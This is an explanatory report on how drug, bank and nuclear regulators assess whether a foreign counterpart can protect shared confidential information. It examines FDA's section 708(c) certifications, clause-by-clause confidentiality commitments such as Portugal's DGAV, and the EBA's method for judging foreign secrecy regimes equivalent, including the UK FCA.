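# Assessing whether a foreign regulator can protect confidential information before sharing it

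## What regulators share and how it can leak

Regulators in different countries exchange confidential information about the companies they oversee. A drug maker, bank or reactor designer may do business in a dozen countries, but each regulator's powers mostly end at its own border, so agencies send each other inspection findings, bank examinations and engineering reviews. Much of this is non-public information, meaning that the sender's own law protects it from release. Before sending it, an agency has to judge whether its counterpart (the foreign regulator or government body receiving it) can keep it secret. Drug, financial and nuclear regulators have been making that judgement for decades. Whoever holds advanced AI models now faces much the same problem when governments want access to them.

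### Why they share at all

*Public Information; Communications With State and Foreign Government Officials* (FDA, 1995) traces the history of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on sharing records with foreign officials. When FDA first published the rules in 1974, giving a record to a foreign official generally had the same status as giving it to any member of the public, so anyone else who asked could have it too. The commissioner warned at the time that unless regulators could exchange information without having to publish it, FDA "will lose its sources of important information". In 1993 the agency changed the rule so that it could send confidential commercial information to foreign counterparts under set conditions and still withhold it from everyone else. Two years later it proposed similar treatment for draft regulations and other unfinished decisions. It cited growing trade,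 shrinking budgets, and agencies duplicating each other's work.

The saving is clearest in drug inspections. At the end of September 2025, 4,816 foreign drug establishments were on FDA's register, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. For that fiscal year, FDA recognised 393 inspections by foreign regulators, 368 of them in the European Union, and its own inspectors need not repeat those visits. FDA also shares its findings with EU regulators. An FDA inspector's report on an American factory describes what the factory does wrong and may also describe how it makes the product. Under a 2017 arrangement listed in the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Confidentiality arrangements*, FDA can send EU regulators the full report, including trade secrets, so that they can decide from the findings whether the site is a concern. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of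 Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) explains that EU states do not duplicate FDA's inspections, though both sides keep the right to inspect in person.

Bank supervisors tend to share information continually rather than in a single document. A bank with subsidiaries abroad has a home supervisor, who oversees the whole group, and host supervisors, who each oversee the local part. They need information from each other because trouble at the parent can spread to a healthy subsidiary, and vice versa. They share it through a supervisory college, a standing group for that one bank. In *Supervisory colleges* (2026), the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lists examples of what members might exchange, including stress-test results, capital and liquidity plans, significant findings from reviews, action against the bank, and crisis plans. Not every member sees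 all of this information. A few supervisors with the largest stakes may form a core college within the wider one, and the Committee suggests that capital and liquidity plans may be suitable only for the core. It also acknowledges that members may share information less effectively as a college grows.

The nuclear example is a design review. Utilities in Ontario and Tennessee are preparing to build the same small reactor, GE-Hitachi's BWRX-300, whose containment and reactor building use steel-plate composite modules. Canadian design standards do not explicitly cover that material as the company proposes to use it. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) jointly reviewed the company's report on the method and published the result as *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel* (2025). They found the method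 an acceptable way to meet both countries' requirements, though the NRC attached conditions and the CNSC added comments. Each regulator kept control of its own licensing decision. The joint review did not include extra material that the Ontario utility had filed in Canada, so even two very close partners did not share everything. The NRC has information-exchange arrangements with 50 countries, according to its *Bilateral Relations*.

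### What the law protects, and whom a leak harms

EMA's 2010 confidentiality commitment to FDA, which FDA publishes as *EMA Europe*, lists five kinds of non-public information: trade secrets, confidential commercial information, personal information, law-enforcement information, and internal papers that precede a decision.

Trade secrets and commercial information matter most to companies. Under the *Memorandum of Cooperation* (2021) between the NRC and its Japanese counterpart, information is proprietary if the person holding it could gain an unfair commercial advantage over those without it. Once a rival has learned a company's manufacturing process, the regulator cannot restore the company's lead. Over time, the public may also lose research that firms no longer think worth funding, which is why FDA's 1995 notice listed research incentives among the interests at stake.

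Leaks of other kinds of information harm different parties. Leaked personal information can identify a patient in a drug trial. A company that learns of an investigation early has time to hide or destroy evidence. A leaked draft hurts the agency that wrote it, because officials stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to become public. The leak may also favour whichever company sees the draft first.

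Bank supervisors have their own category of confidential information. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, define confidential supervisory information to include examination reports, supervisory assessments and correspondence, along with anything derived from them. Even a counterpart's two-page summary of an examination report is therefore as confidential as the report. If this information leaks, depositors and lenders may withdraw their money over a weakness that supervisors were already fixing. The same rules let the Board delay releasing other information that would allow speculators to profit unfairly.

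A regulator that sends a trade secret abroad is often risking a company's property, and the company may have little say once the file has gone. FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure of Non-Public Information* (2023), a guide for its staff, warns that an owner may sue the agency and its employees for damages over an improper disclosure, and that employees may face criminal penalties. Regulators keep some secrets out of these exchanges entirely. The NRC's memorandum with Japan covers only unclassified information, and the two agencies do not intend to share nuclear information related to proliferation-sensitive technologies.

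### How information escapes after it arrives

For the sender's purposes, information has leaked once it reaches anyone, or is used for any purpose, that the sender did not agree to, even if it is never made public. The sender can identify the likely routes for a leak by asking three questions about the counterpart.

| Route | What happens | Question that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information request | A journalist, competitor or citizen asks for the record under a public-access law | May the counterpart keep the secret in law? |
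| Court or parliamentary order | A judge or a legislature compels the counterpart to hand it over | May it keep the secret in law? |
| Request from another ministry | Tax officials, prosecutors or an intelligence service ask for the file | Is it free to refuse? |
| Staff leak | A present or former official passes it on, deliberately or by mistake | Can it keep the secret in practice? |
| Cyberattack | An intruder copies it from the counterpart's systems | Can it keep the secret in practice? |
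| Use for a purpose never agreed | The file stays inside government but serves some other end | May it keep the secret in law, and is it free to refuse? |

The most ordinary way for shared information to leak is through a freedom-of-information request, because it requires no wrongdoing. Officials who are willing to keep a file confidential may still have to release it unless an exemption in the statute applies. In 2010, EMA told FDA which exemption in the EU's access rules it would use.

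Regulators find it harder to refuse courts and parliaments than others who demand a foreign regulator's information. In *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), the Basel Committee expects a bank supervisor to be able to refuse any demand for a foreign supervisor's information except a court order or a mandate from a legislature. A supervisor compelled to release information has to tell the sender promptly what it must release and why. EMA similarly promised FDA that it would give warning and seek protective handling, but it made an exception for obligations that the European Court of Justice might impose. An agency probably can't offer much more where courts bind the government, so the sender's task is to find out how broad the exceptions are.

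Requests from other parts of government are routine, but they are easy to underrate because nothing becomes public. A staff manual from FDA (2022) names the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the Internal Revenue Service and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the bodies that regularly ask FDA's drug centre for non-public information. There is no obvious reason to expect ministries in other countries to ask their regulators less often.

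Onward disclosure occurs when the recipient passes shared information to anyone else, including another part of its own government. Regulators disagree on when this amounts to a leak. FDA counts it as unauthorised if the unit receiving the information has not itself given FDA a commitment. Under the NRC memorandum with Japan, the recipient may pass marked documents to other government departments without asking the sender if it records a need to know in each case and confirms that nobody will use them for private commercial purposes. If the secret belongs to a third party, the owner must first consent in writing.

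Even a regulator with a clear right to refuse may find it unwise to use that right if its budget or its chief's job depends on a minister. The sender won't find this in the statutes. Here the sender is assessing the regulator's independence, which is its ability to refuse ministers, intelligence services and industry when they want information it holds.

Staff leaks and cyberattacks call for a different kind of evidence. The Federal Reserve forbids its staff to disclose non-public information to anyone not entitled to it for official duties, and the Basel Committee expects supervisors to back such rules with sanctions. But a sender cannot learn from a ban how many people have access to the information. FDA takes a broad view of disclosure, which includes inadvertent releases, disclosures on video calls, and break-ins to the counterpart's systems. The counterpart is also a victim of a break-in,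 but that hardly matters to the owner of the information.

Misuse is probably the hardest kind of leak to detect, because the file can stay where it should, properly marked, while someone uses it to build a tax case or help a domestic manufacturer. The Basel Committee limits the use of shared information to supervisory purposes, whether for one bank or the banking system. A sender has to ask whether the counterpart's law imposes a similar limit and whether the counterpart could comply with it under pressure.

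A fourth question is whether the counterpart will reciprocate by offering comparable information and comparable protection, though the answer doesn't reveal how information might leak. According to FDA's 1995 notice, US state officials could send FDA confidential findings from drug trials, but FDA often could not share similar information in return, and decisions on both sides suffered. Reciprocity may also give the counterpart a reason to be careful, since the sender holds its confidential information too, but an agency with that incentive can still be careless.

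### A promise is not an assessment

A confidentiality commitment is a signed statement that an agency has the legal authority to protect shared information and will not disclose it. FDA requires one before it shares information. The statement is useful, but the agency is vouching for itself, as EMA did in 2010 when it affirmed its authority to protect FDA's confidential information. The Basel Committee calls the equivalent documents in banking a "promise of intent" that is not necessarily legally binding. The Federal Reserve must obtain a foreign supervisor's agreement to keep information confidential where necessary. Under the rule, as reprinted by BankersOnline, that agreement holds only "to the extent possible under applicable law", and signing it does not establish how much protection the law allows.

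In an assessment, the sender gathers evidence and reaches its own finding. The Basel Committee asks for this too and sets three criteria. Materiality means enough cross-border business to justify the arrangement. Equivalence means that the counterpart's legal treatment of information meets confidentiality requirements equivalent to the sender's. Reliability is the ability to protect and share information in practice, which the sender judges from such things as judicial and political credibility and regulatory track record. This last criterion combines practice and independence, which are safer to assess separately because a regulator can have excellent security and still face interference from a minister.

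A 2017 commitment formally recognised that FDA's EU counterparts had the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect confidential information, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA and EMA sign confidentiality commitment* reported. Reading statutes can be enough to establish authority, but showing demonstrated ability requires evidence of how a regulator has acted. FDA also had to sign a separate agreement with each EU country before sharing unredacted inspection reports, according to Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*.

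Promises are still useful after an assessment, because the assessment describes a counterpart only on the day the sender made it, and laws and governments change. In 2010 EMA also undertook to tell FDA of any change in law or policy that would affect its ability to keep its commitments. The American and Japanese nuclear regulators expect each other to say immediately if either foresees that it cannot comply. Information can remain sensitive after cooperation ends, so the 2019 memorandum between the Canadian and US nuclear regulators, which CNSC has published, provides for its protection to continue.

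The order of the assessment follows from the routes by which information can leak. The sender starts with the standard that its own law sets for sending information abroad, because that determines what it has to establish about the counterpart. It then reads the counterpart's secrecy law, which takes little work and can end the assessment early, because encryption does not help if a statute requires publication. Next it examines the counterpart's security practice, and then its independence from the rest of the government. Law, practice and independence are best treated as pass-or-fail tests, since each concerns a different route and strength in one cannot offset weakness in another. Reciprocity comes after these tests because receiving useful information in return does not prevent a leak. Finally, the sender decides whether to send the whole file, a redacted version or nothing, and agrees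 with the counterpart on what each will do if the information gets out.

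## How the US drug regulator certifies a counterpart

The more a leak could harm a company, the stricter the standard FDA must apply before it sends information abroad. FDA can share its own unfinished drafts on fairly light assurances. For confidential commercial information, such as a drug maker's sales figures or the names of its suppliers, it needs signed assurances. Before FDA sends a trade secret without the company's permission, the head of FDA must certify that the foreign counterpart can protect it.

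| Information | What the counterpart provides | What FDA must find | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's unfinished drafts | Authority to protect them and an undertaking not to release them | The exchange is reasonably necessary for regulatory cooperation | Designated officials |
| Confidential commercial information | A written statement of authority and a written commitment | The company consents, or sharing serves public health | Designated officials across the agency |
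| Trade secrets, without the company's permission | A written agreement that limits release and, for inspection findings, use | The counterpart has "authority and demonstrated ability", and the law permits this particular transfer | The Commissioner certifies, then senior officials approve transfers |

### Drafts and commercial information

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 20.89 (reproduced by FindLaw), covers the first two kinds of information. A foreign agency that receives a draft must have the authority to keep it from the public, and must not release it until FDA confirms in writing that it is no longer confidential. FDA used to require a signed statement to that effect, but dropped the requirement in a final rule in the Federal Register (2000). Some foreign officials had been reluctant to sign because they did not know who in their government could. Others worried that a signature would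 create an international agreement needing their legislature's consent. Without the signature, FDA could not send them the draft or work on it with them. A pharmaceutical trade association opposed the change, and FDA answered that these drafts normally contain no company information, so a leak would hurt only governments.

FDA's current practice looks stricter than the regulation. Its drug centre's page, *International Agreements & Information Sharing*, requires a confidentiality commitment and makes no exception for drafts.

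The counterpart must give FDA a written statement establishing its authority to protect commercial information from public disclosure, and a written promise not to release the information without the company's permission or FDA's confirmation that it is no longer confidential. FDA also needs a reason to share, which by 2000 was almost always the company's consent, since sharing generally helped the company get its product approved or marketed abroad. Without consent, and apart from a special provision for visiting scientists, FDA must find that public health would benefit if the foreign government had the information. FDA's examples included a company that might have committed fraud. FDA declined to notify companies of these transfers because a notice could warn them that a regulator was about to act.

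The regulation does not require FDA to check the counterpart's record. But FDA said in 2000 that before any such disclosure it examined why the requester needed the information, which laws and regulations would protect it, and who would receive it. One commenter wanted FDA to require more from international organisations, including a summary of each one's internal secrecy rules. FDA refused to create a formal application, partly because the United States already belonged to the organisations likely to request information.

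A strict rule also has drawbacks. Pink Sheet's *Confidential Information Release May Require Written Authorization* reported that FDA defended the 1993 version of the regulation by citing two biological drugs whose approval times in Europe and America had differed because regulators could not share data. In a worse case, in Haiti, a contaminated medicine caused kidney failure and killed nearly 90 children. The Pan American Health Organization, which was helping to investigate, asked FDA for its inspection report on the manufacturer. The report contained commercial information, which the regulation then allowed FDA to share with governments but not with international organisations. FDA provided the report only after other sources had made the information public. The 2000 rule allowed FDA to share such information with international organisations as well.

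### "Authority and demonstrated ability"

Under the regulation, FDA generally cannot send a foreign official a trade secret about manufacturing unless the company that submitted it agrees in writing. Congress created another route in 2012 by adding section 708(c) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section lets FDA agree to provide trade secrets to a foreign government only if FDA has certified that the government has the "authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secret information from disclosure".

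The section does not define *authority*, *demonstrated* or *ability*. *Authority* most naturally means legal power. The counterpart must be able to refuse a request for the file without breaking its own law. *Ability* covers what a statute can't provide, such as secure systems and officials who will actually refuse. *Demonstrated* means shown by past conduct, so a regulator whose secrecy law took effect last month might have the authority but would have little record of using it. The counterpart has to meet both conditions because *and* joins them.

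The phrase "from disclosure" also widens the test. For commercial information, the regulation refers to *public* disclosure. Section 708(c) omits the word "public", so on a natural reading it also covers a secret passed privately to another ministry.

Demonstrated ability to protect information is the harder half of the certification to establish. A counterpart with no known leaks may be careful, but it may also have missed leaks or handled little that anyone wanted. The sender has to know what the counterpart has held, and for how long, before a clean record is much evidence of ability.

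The Secretary of Health and Human Services holds the power to certify a counterpart and may delegate it only to the FDA Commissioner. The statute doesn't explain this limit, but the most likely reason is that one certification can support years of transfers, so a mistake can do more harm than wrongly sending a single file. The limit also keeps the decision away from officials who want to send a particular file. Once the Commissioner has certified a counterpart, many more officials can approve individual transfers. FDA's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Foreign Governments* (2019) has 20 entries for officials who may approve transfers of trade secrets, mostly office directors and their deputies. The equivalent list for drafts and commercial information, in FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020), has 96. In its 2000 rule, FDA rejected a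 proposal that only the Commissioner should approve disclosures of commercial information to international organisations, because delegation had made exchanges more efficient.

### When a trade secret may be sent

Even a certified counterpart cannot receive every trade secret. FDA may send it information about a factory inspection only if the counterpart has the authority to obtain the same information some other way and the agreement limits use of the information to civil regulatory purposes. The first condition reduces the extra exposure for the company, since the counterpart could have demanded the details from the factory anyway. The second should prevent the information from being used in a criminal prosecution.

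FDA may send other trade secrets only as part of an investigation, or to alert the foreign government that it may need to start one. FDA must also have reasonable grounds to believe that a drug has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. Without the company's permission, FDA therefore cannot send a regulator the manufacturing section of an American drug application just to speed up that regulator's own review.

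FDA was slow to use this power. In a discussion published by the Center for Biosimilars, the lawyer Ha Kung Wong noted that FDA had been able to share trade secrets with European regulators since 2012 but had given them only redacted reports. That changed with the 2017 commitment between FDA, EMA and the European Commission's health directorate, DG SANTE.

### Portugal's commitment, clause by clause

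Portugal's Directorate General of Food and Veterinary (DGAV) signed its confidentiality commitment on 14 December 2022, and FDA signed a matching one on 21 March 2023. FDA publishes such documents under the title *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment*. DGAV's statement records that the Commissioner has certified DGAV and that FDA may therefore, at its discretion, give it certain drug trade secrets on request. In the statement, DGAV also makes six undertakings.

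In **Clause 1**, the statement of authority, DGAV affirms that it can protect FDA's non-public information from public disclosure, but it cites no Portuguese law, so a reader cannot check the claim from the document. By contrast, FDA's 2023 commitment to BVL, the German federal office that regulates veterinary medicines, names the EU regulation and the German act that require BVL to protect trade secrets.

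**Clause 2** forbids public disclosure unless the information's owner agrees in writing, the individual concerned agrees (if the information is personal), or FDA states that the information is no longer non-public.

**Clause 3** is stricter because it deals with trade secrets. To release them, DGAV needs the company's written permission or a declaration of a relevant US public health emergency; a statement from FDA is no longer enough. The clause refers to a declaration by the FDA Commissioner, but the statute refers to one by the Secretary. The slip is small, but in an emergency DGAV would need to know whose declaration counts.

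Clause 4 repeats the conditions for inspection findings. DGAV affirms that it has the authority to obtain such information by other means, and promises to use it only for civil, administrative regulatory purposes. The statute allows the agreement itself to establish that DGAV has this authority, so FDA may rely on DGAV's statement.

Clause 5 covers courts and legislatures much as EMA's 2010 commitment did. DGAV promises to warn FDA promptly and to try to keep the information from becoming public. The clause does not mention ministries, police or intelligence services. Clauses 3 and 4 give trade secrets some protection from these bodies, but for commercial information clause 2 rules out only *public* disclosure. FDA would treat a transfer to an agency outside the commitment as unauthorised, but DGAV has not explicitly promised to refuse one.

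Like EMA's commitment, Clause 6 requires DGAV to report relevant changes in its law or policy, but it would not require DGAV to report that its security staff had left.

DGAV also agrees to give FDA information it receives through EMA or DG SANTE the same protection from public disclosure. The document ends by disclaiming any intention to create rights or obligations under international or other law, so FDA has little prospect of enforcing it in court.

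The most important omission from the six clauses is security, as they do not mention computer systems, the destruction of files or limits on which staff may see them. FDA certified DGAV's ability to protect trade secrets without obtaining written promises on these matters, where ability counts most. Later commitments cover more. The September 2024 commitment from ANVISA, Brazil's health regulator, has 11 clauses. The five additional ones cover security standards, the protection of systems, destruction of files, access by need, and prompt reports of breaches. DGAV accepted similar terms in May 2025 in a second commitment, which covers FDA-regulated products in general. The second commitment contains no certification, but it probably fills most of the gap because its security terms apply to non-public information from FDA and do not exclude drug trade secrets.

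### Which regulators FDA has certified

FDA's public list, *Confidentiality Commitments*, had about 125 entries in February 2022, covering 42 countries, European bodies and the World Health Organization. There were fewer agencies than entries because many agencies had separate commitments for different products or had signed more than once. All 27 EU members were on the list, but China was not. India appeared only for food, and South Africa was the only African country.

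FDA's list does not mark which regulators are certified, so any total is an estimate. The European certifications seem to accompany commitments with EU or British regulators that are dated August 2017 or later and cover only human or veterinary drugs. The list has 37 of these. The commitment to EMA and DG SANTE, dated 11 August 2017, was among the first and records a certification. The one from the UK's medicines regulator, dated that November, cites section 708(c). If the others also involved certification, FDA had made certifications under about 37 commitments by early 2022. At least six more followed, with DGAV, BVL, ANVISA, two branches of Health Canada (January 2025), Switzerland's Swissmedic (mid-2025) and two Japanese bodies (July 2026). The total is therefore roughly 43, though FDA may have signed others.

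Much of the pattern arises because FDA and European regulators rely on each other's inspections. According to slides from FDA (2024), the agency's work on mutual recognition agreements includes ensuring that information-exchange arrangements are in place.

FDA's familiarity with a regulator also seems to matter. Regulators in Brazil, Canada, Switzerland and Japan had all held ordinary commitments with FDA for more than a decade before their certification, so FDA could judge them on past dealings. DGAV's certification is harder to explain this way, because Portugal's only drug commitment on the 2022 list belonged to a different agency. DGAV may have shown its ability by handling confidential files within the EU, but its commitment does not mention this.

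FDA certifies particular agencies, although section 708(c) refers to certifying a government. On 23 July 2026, FDA signed a commitment to Japan's Pharmaceutical Safety Bureau and Japan's medicines agency, PMDA. The commitment records that the Commissioner has certified both. FDA signed another commitment that day to the Health Policy Bureau, which is in the same ministry as the Pharmaceutical Safety Bureau, but that document contains no certification. In Portugal, FDA staff may send trade secrets to DGAV but have no authority to send any non-public information to the Portuguese Institute of Sea and Atmosphere. The institute may still send its own non-public information to FDA.

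FDA also has to decide which levels of a foreign government to trust with confidential information. If Spain's medicines agency needs to tell regional authorities about something it learned from FDA, it is under an additional requirement to use only general terms, remove the non-public information, and show FDA the text first. Germany's state authorities are treated differently because FDA understands the commitment from ZLG, their central body for health protection, to be a commitment from them as well.

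### The evidence behind a certification

The certified commitments state the Commissioner's conclusion in a single sentence and do not describe the evidence for it. Section 708(c) lists no evidence that FDA must collect and does not require a questionnaire, a site visit or a review of past incidents.

Under FDA's 2023 guide on unauthorised disclosures, the agency's foreign offices are responsible for analysing counterparts in their regions. The Office of Trade and Global Partnerships leads on developing the commitments and keeps records of disclosure incidents. Those records would be obvious evidence of whether a counterpart had demonstrated its ability to protect confidential information, as would answers to the questions FDA described in 2000 about need, legal protection and recipients. But the guide does not connect either kind of evidence to certification.

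Staff Manual Guide 2830.3 may contain more detail. FDA's drug centre tells staff to follow it whenever they share non-public information, and the 2023 guide refers staff to it for the procedures FDA's centres use to handle requests, including company consent and redaction. FDA's *General Administration, Volume III*, an index of staff guides, lists one on sharing such information with foreign officials and handling what they send in return. None of this explains how the Commissioner decides that an ability is "demonstrated", so a regulator that copied FDA's standard would still have to design its own examination.

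### How other drug regulators treat FDA

FDA's commitments to other regulators partly show what those regulators require from a recipient. In its commitment to ANVISA, FDA affirms its authority to protect information, cites the US statutes that provide that authority, and promises security measures. The document records ANVISA's authority to send information but includes no finding by ANVISA that FDA has demonstrated an ability to protect it. FDA's commitments to EMA and Swissmedic have no such finding either. These regulators may well have made their own inquiries, but none of them formally certifies FDA in these documents.

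The agencies bargain over the wording of their commitments. Swissmedic's mostly uses "should" where that of ANVISA, Brazil's regulator, uses "will", and adds that it is not legally binding. FDA's commitment to Swissmedic is similarly soft. Health Canada's branches promised to "endeavour to protect" FDA's information after a breach, while ANVISA promised simply to protect it. The Commissioner certified all three. Softer verbs may reflect a fear of signing a treaty by accident, which many officials had in the 1990s, rather than weaker protection. The firmness of a commitment is therefore poor evidence of how safe the information will be, and the law behind it deserves more attention.

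### Should FDA publish its method?

Lutter and Zorn examined FDA's cooperation with the European Union in a report for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. They found ample public information about FDA's agreements but nothing meaningful about its progress in carrying them out, and recommended regular disclosure. Their criticism was about cooperation in general, but it applies even more to certification. A company whose manufacturing process FDA sends abroad can read the recipient's promises but not FDA's reasons for believing them. Section 708(c) does not require FDA to publish those reasons or consult the company. It also sets no expiry date for certifications, so an outsider cannot tell whether FDA has reassessed a regulator it certified in 2017.

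There is a good argument for keeping part of this private. If FDA published a finding that a counterpart stored files badly, it would show intruders where to look. A published finding about a gap in the counterpart's secrecy law would help anyone trying to obtain the files through a request. Counterparts would also have less reason to answer FDA's questions candidly. Publishing only the favourable reports would not solve the problem, because readers would draw conclusions about the missing ones.

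That argument applies to findings about particular regulators. It is a much weaker reason to keep the criteria secret, because they expose nobody's weaknesses and publishing them would help a counterpart prepare. FDA could also publish the date of each certification, the foreign laws it relied on and when it last checked them. The commitment to BVL already names the laws. An independent auditor could read a sample of the findings in confidence and report whether FDA had followed its criteria.

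## Reading the counterpart's secrecy law

FDA has not published how it reads foreign secrecy laws, but European bank supervisors have published their method. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, compares foreign secrecy laws with the EU's and lists the foreign authorities whose regimes it finds equivalent.

EBA makes the comparison because of the Capital Requirements Directive, the EU's main law on bank supervision. EBA's *Final Report On guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality regimes* (2020) reproduces the relevant article, which lets a supervisor from outside the EU join a bank's supervisory college only if its confidentiality requirements are equivalent "in the opinion of all competent authorities". The directive sets a similar condition for agreements to exchange information. Having every national supervisor read every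 foreign statute would take an enormous amount of work, and one dissenter could keep a useful member out of a college. EBA therefore makes the comparison once and issues the result as guidelines. National authorities must make every effort to follow them, and must tell EBA why if they don't. In EBA's *Recommendations compliance table* (2015), almost all the authorities that replied said they complied with the first list. Croatia's central bank was using the list to admit foreign supervisors to colleges as observers.

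### What the four principles require

The method has four principles and a check on penalties. The EBA has published no examples of provisions that fail, so the ones in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| What EBA checks | A provision that should pass | A provision that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as confidential | Any non-public information about an identifiable bank that the authority receives in its work | Only trade secrets, or only files that an official has chosen to stamp |
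| The duty of professional secrecy | Present and former staff, and outside auditors and experts, must keep the information secret indefinitely | Staff must keep it secret "during their employment" |
| Limits on use | The authority may use it only to supervise banks, impose penalties and perform other listed financial tasks | The authority may use it "for any public purpose" |
| Limits on disclosure | The authority may give it only to listed bodies that need it for their duties and have secrecy duties of their own | The authority may give it to any ministry that asks |
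| Penalties for breach | Unauthorised disclosure is an offence, and a named body can enforce the rule | A code of ethics asks staff to be discreet but provides no sanction |

A foreign law does not have to resemble the EU's to pass. EBA's *CRD Equivalence*, a version of the method limited to the Capital Requirements Directive, gives each principle an objective, and the assessor decides whether the foreign provisions achieve it. Requiring a closer resemblance would be awkward because EU law has gaps too. According to EBA's *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022), the directives don't explicitly require member states to define confidential information, and EBA infers a definition from their other articles.

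Information meets that definition if the authority received it in the course of its work, it is not public, and it is not a summary or total in which nobody could identify an individual bank. The EBA also asks whether the law says when information stops being confidential. A law that protected only trade secrets would fail because much of what supervisors send each other does not belong to any company, such as one supervisor's opinion that a bank's managers are incompetent.

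Sometimes the definition of a secret is in case law, and a sender that reads only the statute will miss it. For Japan's Financial Services Agency, the annex to EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) cites both the secrecy duty in the National Public Service Act and a Supreme Court decision of 31 May 1978 about a journalist who had obtained Foreign Ministry telegrams. The court held that a secret must be not publicly known and must also deserve protection in substance, so an official cannot make a document secret just by marking it.

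Professional secrecy, the legal duty of staff not to reveal what they learn at work, must cover everyone who handles the file and continue after they leave. Otherwise an examiner could join a rival bank and disclose the file's contents. Contractors are easy to overlook because a civil-service law may not apply to them. The EBA accepts a duty that exists only in a contract, provided the legal framework includes sanctions for breaching it. For example, the entry for Abu Dhabi's financial regulator cites the secrecy clause in the regulator's employment contracts alongside the statute.

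Limits on use guard against misuse inside the agency. Many secrecy laws forbid officials to release information but don't address what else they may do with it. Rules can meet EBA's standard by defining the permitted purposes "explicitly or implicitly", which is lenient. An implicit limit might come from the law that sets out an agency's functions. For the Bank of Japan, EBA cites the article stating the bank's purposes as well as the one imposing secrecy. An implicit limit protects less than an express one because an agency with broad functions can justify many uses, so a sender with a particularly sensitive file has good reason to ask for an express limit in the agreement.

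Besides supervising banks, an authority may also use the information to oversee insurers and markets, run a deposit-guarantee scheme, conduct monetary policy, investigate breaches of company law or fight money laundering. So even under an equivalent regime, a sender's file may not stay with the team that asked for it.

Much the same is true of disclosure. EBA lists more than a dozen kinds of body that may receive confidential information under the Capital Requirements Directive alone, from central banks to liquidators. What separates this from free circulation is the conditions. The recipient must need the information for its own duties and must keep it secret. Some recipients face further limits:

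- A government department may receive certain information if it is responsible for the law on financial supervision, but not what supervisors learned from an on-the-spot inspection.
- A parliamentary inquiry needs a precise mandate to scrutinise the supervisor, and the information must be strictly necessary for it.
- The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank may receive only aggregate or anonymised data for their assessments of a country's financial sector. They have to read anything else at the supervisor's premises.

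If the information came from another member state, that state's supervisor must expressly agree before the file goes to a parliamentary inquiry or certain other bodies. EU law makes an exception for criminal cases, so a foreign law does not fail merely because prosecutors can obtain a file. A law that let a minister release files whenever the minister thought it desirable would probably fail, because the EBA requires "clearly delineated circumstances", which a minister's opinion does not provide.

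To find the limits on disclosure, a reader also has to look beyond the banking statute, because a later access-to-information law or a procedural code can override its secrecy clause. The EBA's entry for Argentina's central bank therefore includes the country's access-to-information law and its code of civil and commercial procedure, and the entry for Canada's bank supervisor includes the Access to Information Act and the Canada Evidence Act. A practical method is to list each person who might demand the file, find the law that gives them the power to demand it, and establish whether that law or the secrecy law prevails.

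A few authorities have rules specifically for foreign information. The Bank of Japan has an internal rule on confidential information received from foreign authorities, and Peru's financial regulator has a directive on protecting what it exchanges with regulators and international organisations. These rules help a sender because a general secrecy law may have been drafted with only domestic banks in mind.

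The EBA treats penalties as additional information rather than a fifth principle, because the Capital Requirements Directive only implies that a breach should have consequences. For penalties, though, the EBA considers practice as well as law, looking for evidence of "previous relevant and successful enforcement action". An absence of punishments proves little, as does an absence of known leaks. A single well-documented punishment is in some ways more reassuring, although it also shows that a leak occurred.

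In the EBA's blank template, the assessor records the foreign law and a "broad assessment" under each principle, then an overall assessment. The template has no scores and no rule on whether strength under one principle can offset weakness under another. Not allowing such offsets would be safer, because long prison sentences for unlawful disclosure give no protection against disclosures that the law permits.

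### The UK Financial Conduct Authority

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in Britain. In guidelines published on 22 December 2025, EBA (2025) found the FCA's secrecy regime equivalent for bank supervision, payment services, anti-money-laundering work and the handling of failing banks. The guidelines' entry on the FCA consists almost entirely of citations, mainly to sections 348, 349 and 352 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To see how these sections work together, suppose Germany's financial supervisor sends the FCA a letter about weak controls at a British bank's German subsidiary.

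Section 348 defines confidential information as information about any person's business or affairs that the FCA received in carrying out its functions. The letter qualifies. The section excludes information that has lawfully become public and summaries from which nobody could learn about a particular person, so the definition is very close to EBA's. Because it covers only information the FCA received, it may not cover an opinion the FCA forms itself, except to the extent that the opinion reveals what the letter contained. This gap matters less to a foreign sender than to the FCA.

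The FCA may not disclose the letter without the consent of both the German supervisor that supplied it and the bank it concerns. The same prohibition applies to present and former employees, to auditors and experts whom the FCA instructs, and to anyone who obtains the letter from them, directly or indirectly. If the law bound only the FCA's own staff, the German supervisor would have to rely on whatever rules governed the next recipient.

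Section 349 creates the exceptions by letting the Treasury make regulations that permit disclosure to help someone carry out a public function. EBA cites the main set, from 2001, which among other things permits disclosure for criminal investigations and proceedings and restricts how recipients may use the information. This arrangement passes because the exceptions are written down and tied to public functions, and because EU law also allows disclosure in criminal cases. Its weakness is that the Treasury can change the exceptions without a new Act of Parliament, so a sender that relied on section 348 alone could miss an important change. Ministers amended the regulations in 2019 to prepare for Brexit, and EBA cites those amendments too.

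Under section 352, unlawful disclosure is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A defendant can escape conviction by showing that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the information was confidential, and that they took all reasonable precautions. The German supervisor therefore has good reason to mark its letter clearly as confidential.

If a journalist asks the FCA for the letter, section 348 should block the request, because Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another Act forbids an authority to disclose. The EBA's entry for the FCA doesn't cite the Freedom of Information Act, although its entries for several other countries cite the equivalent law. An outsider checking the finding therefore has to work out how section 348 and the exemption fit together.

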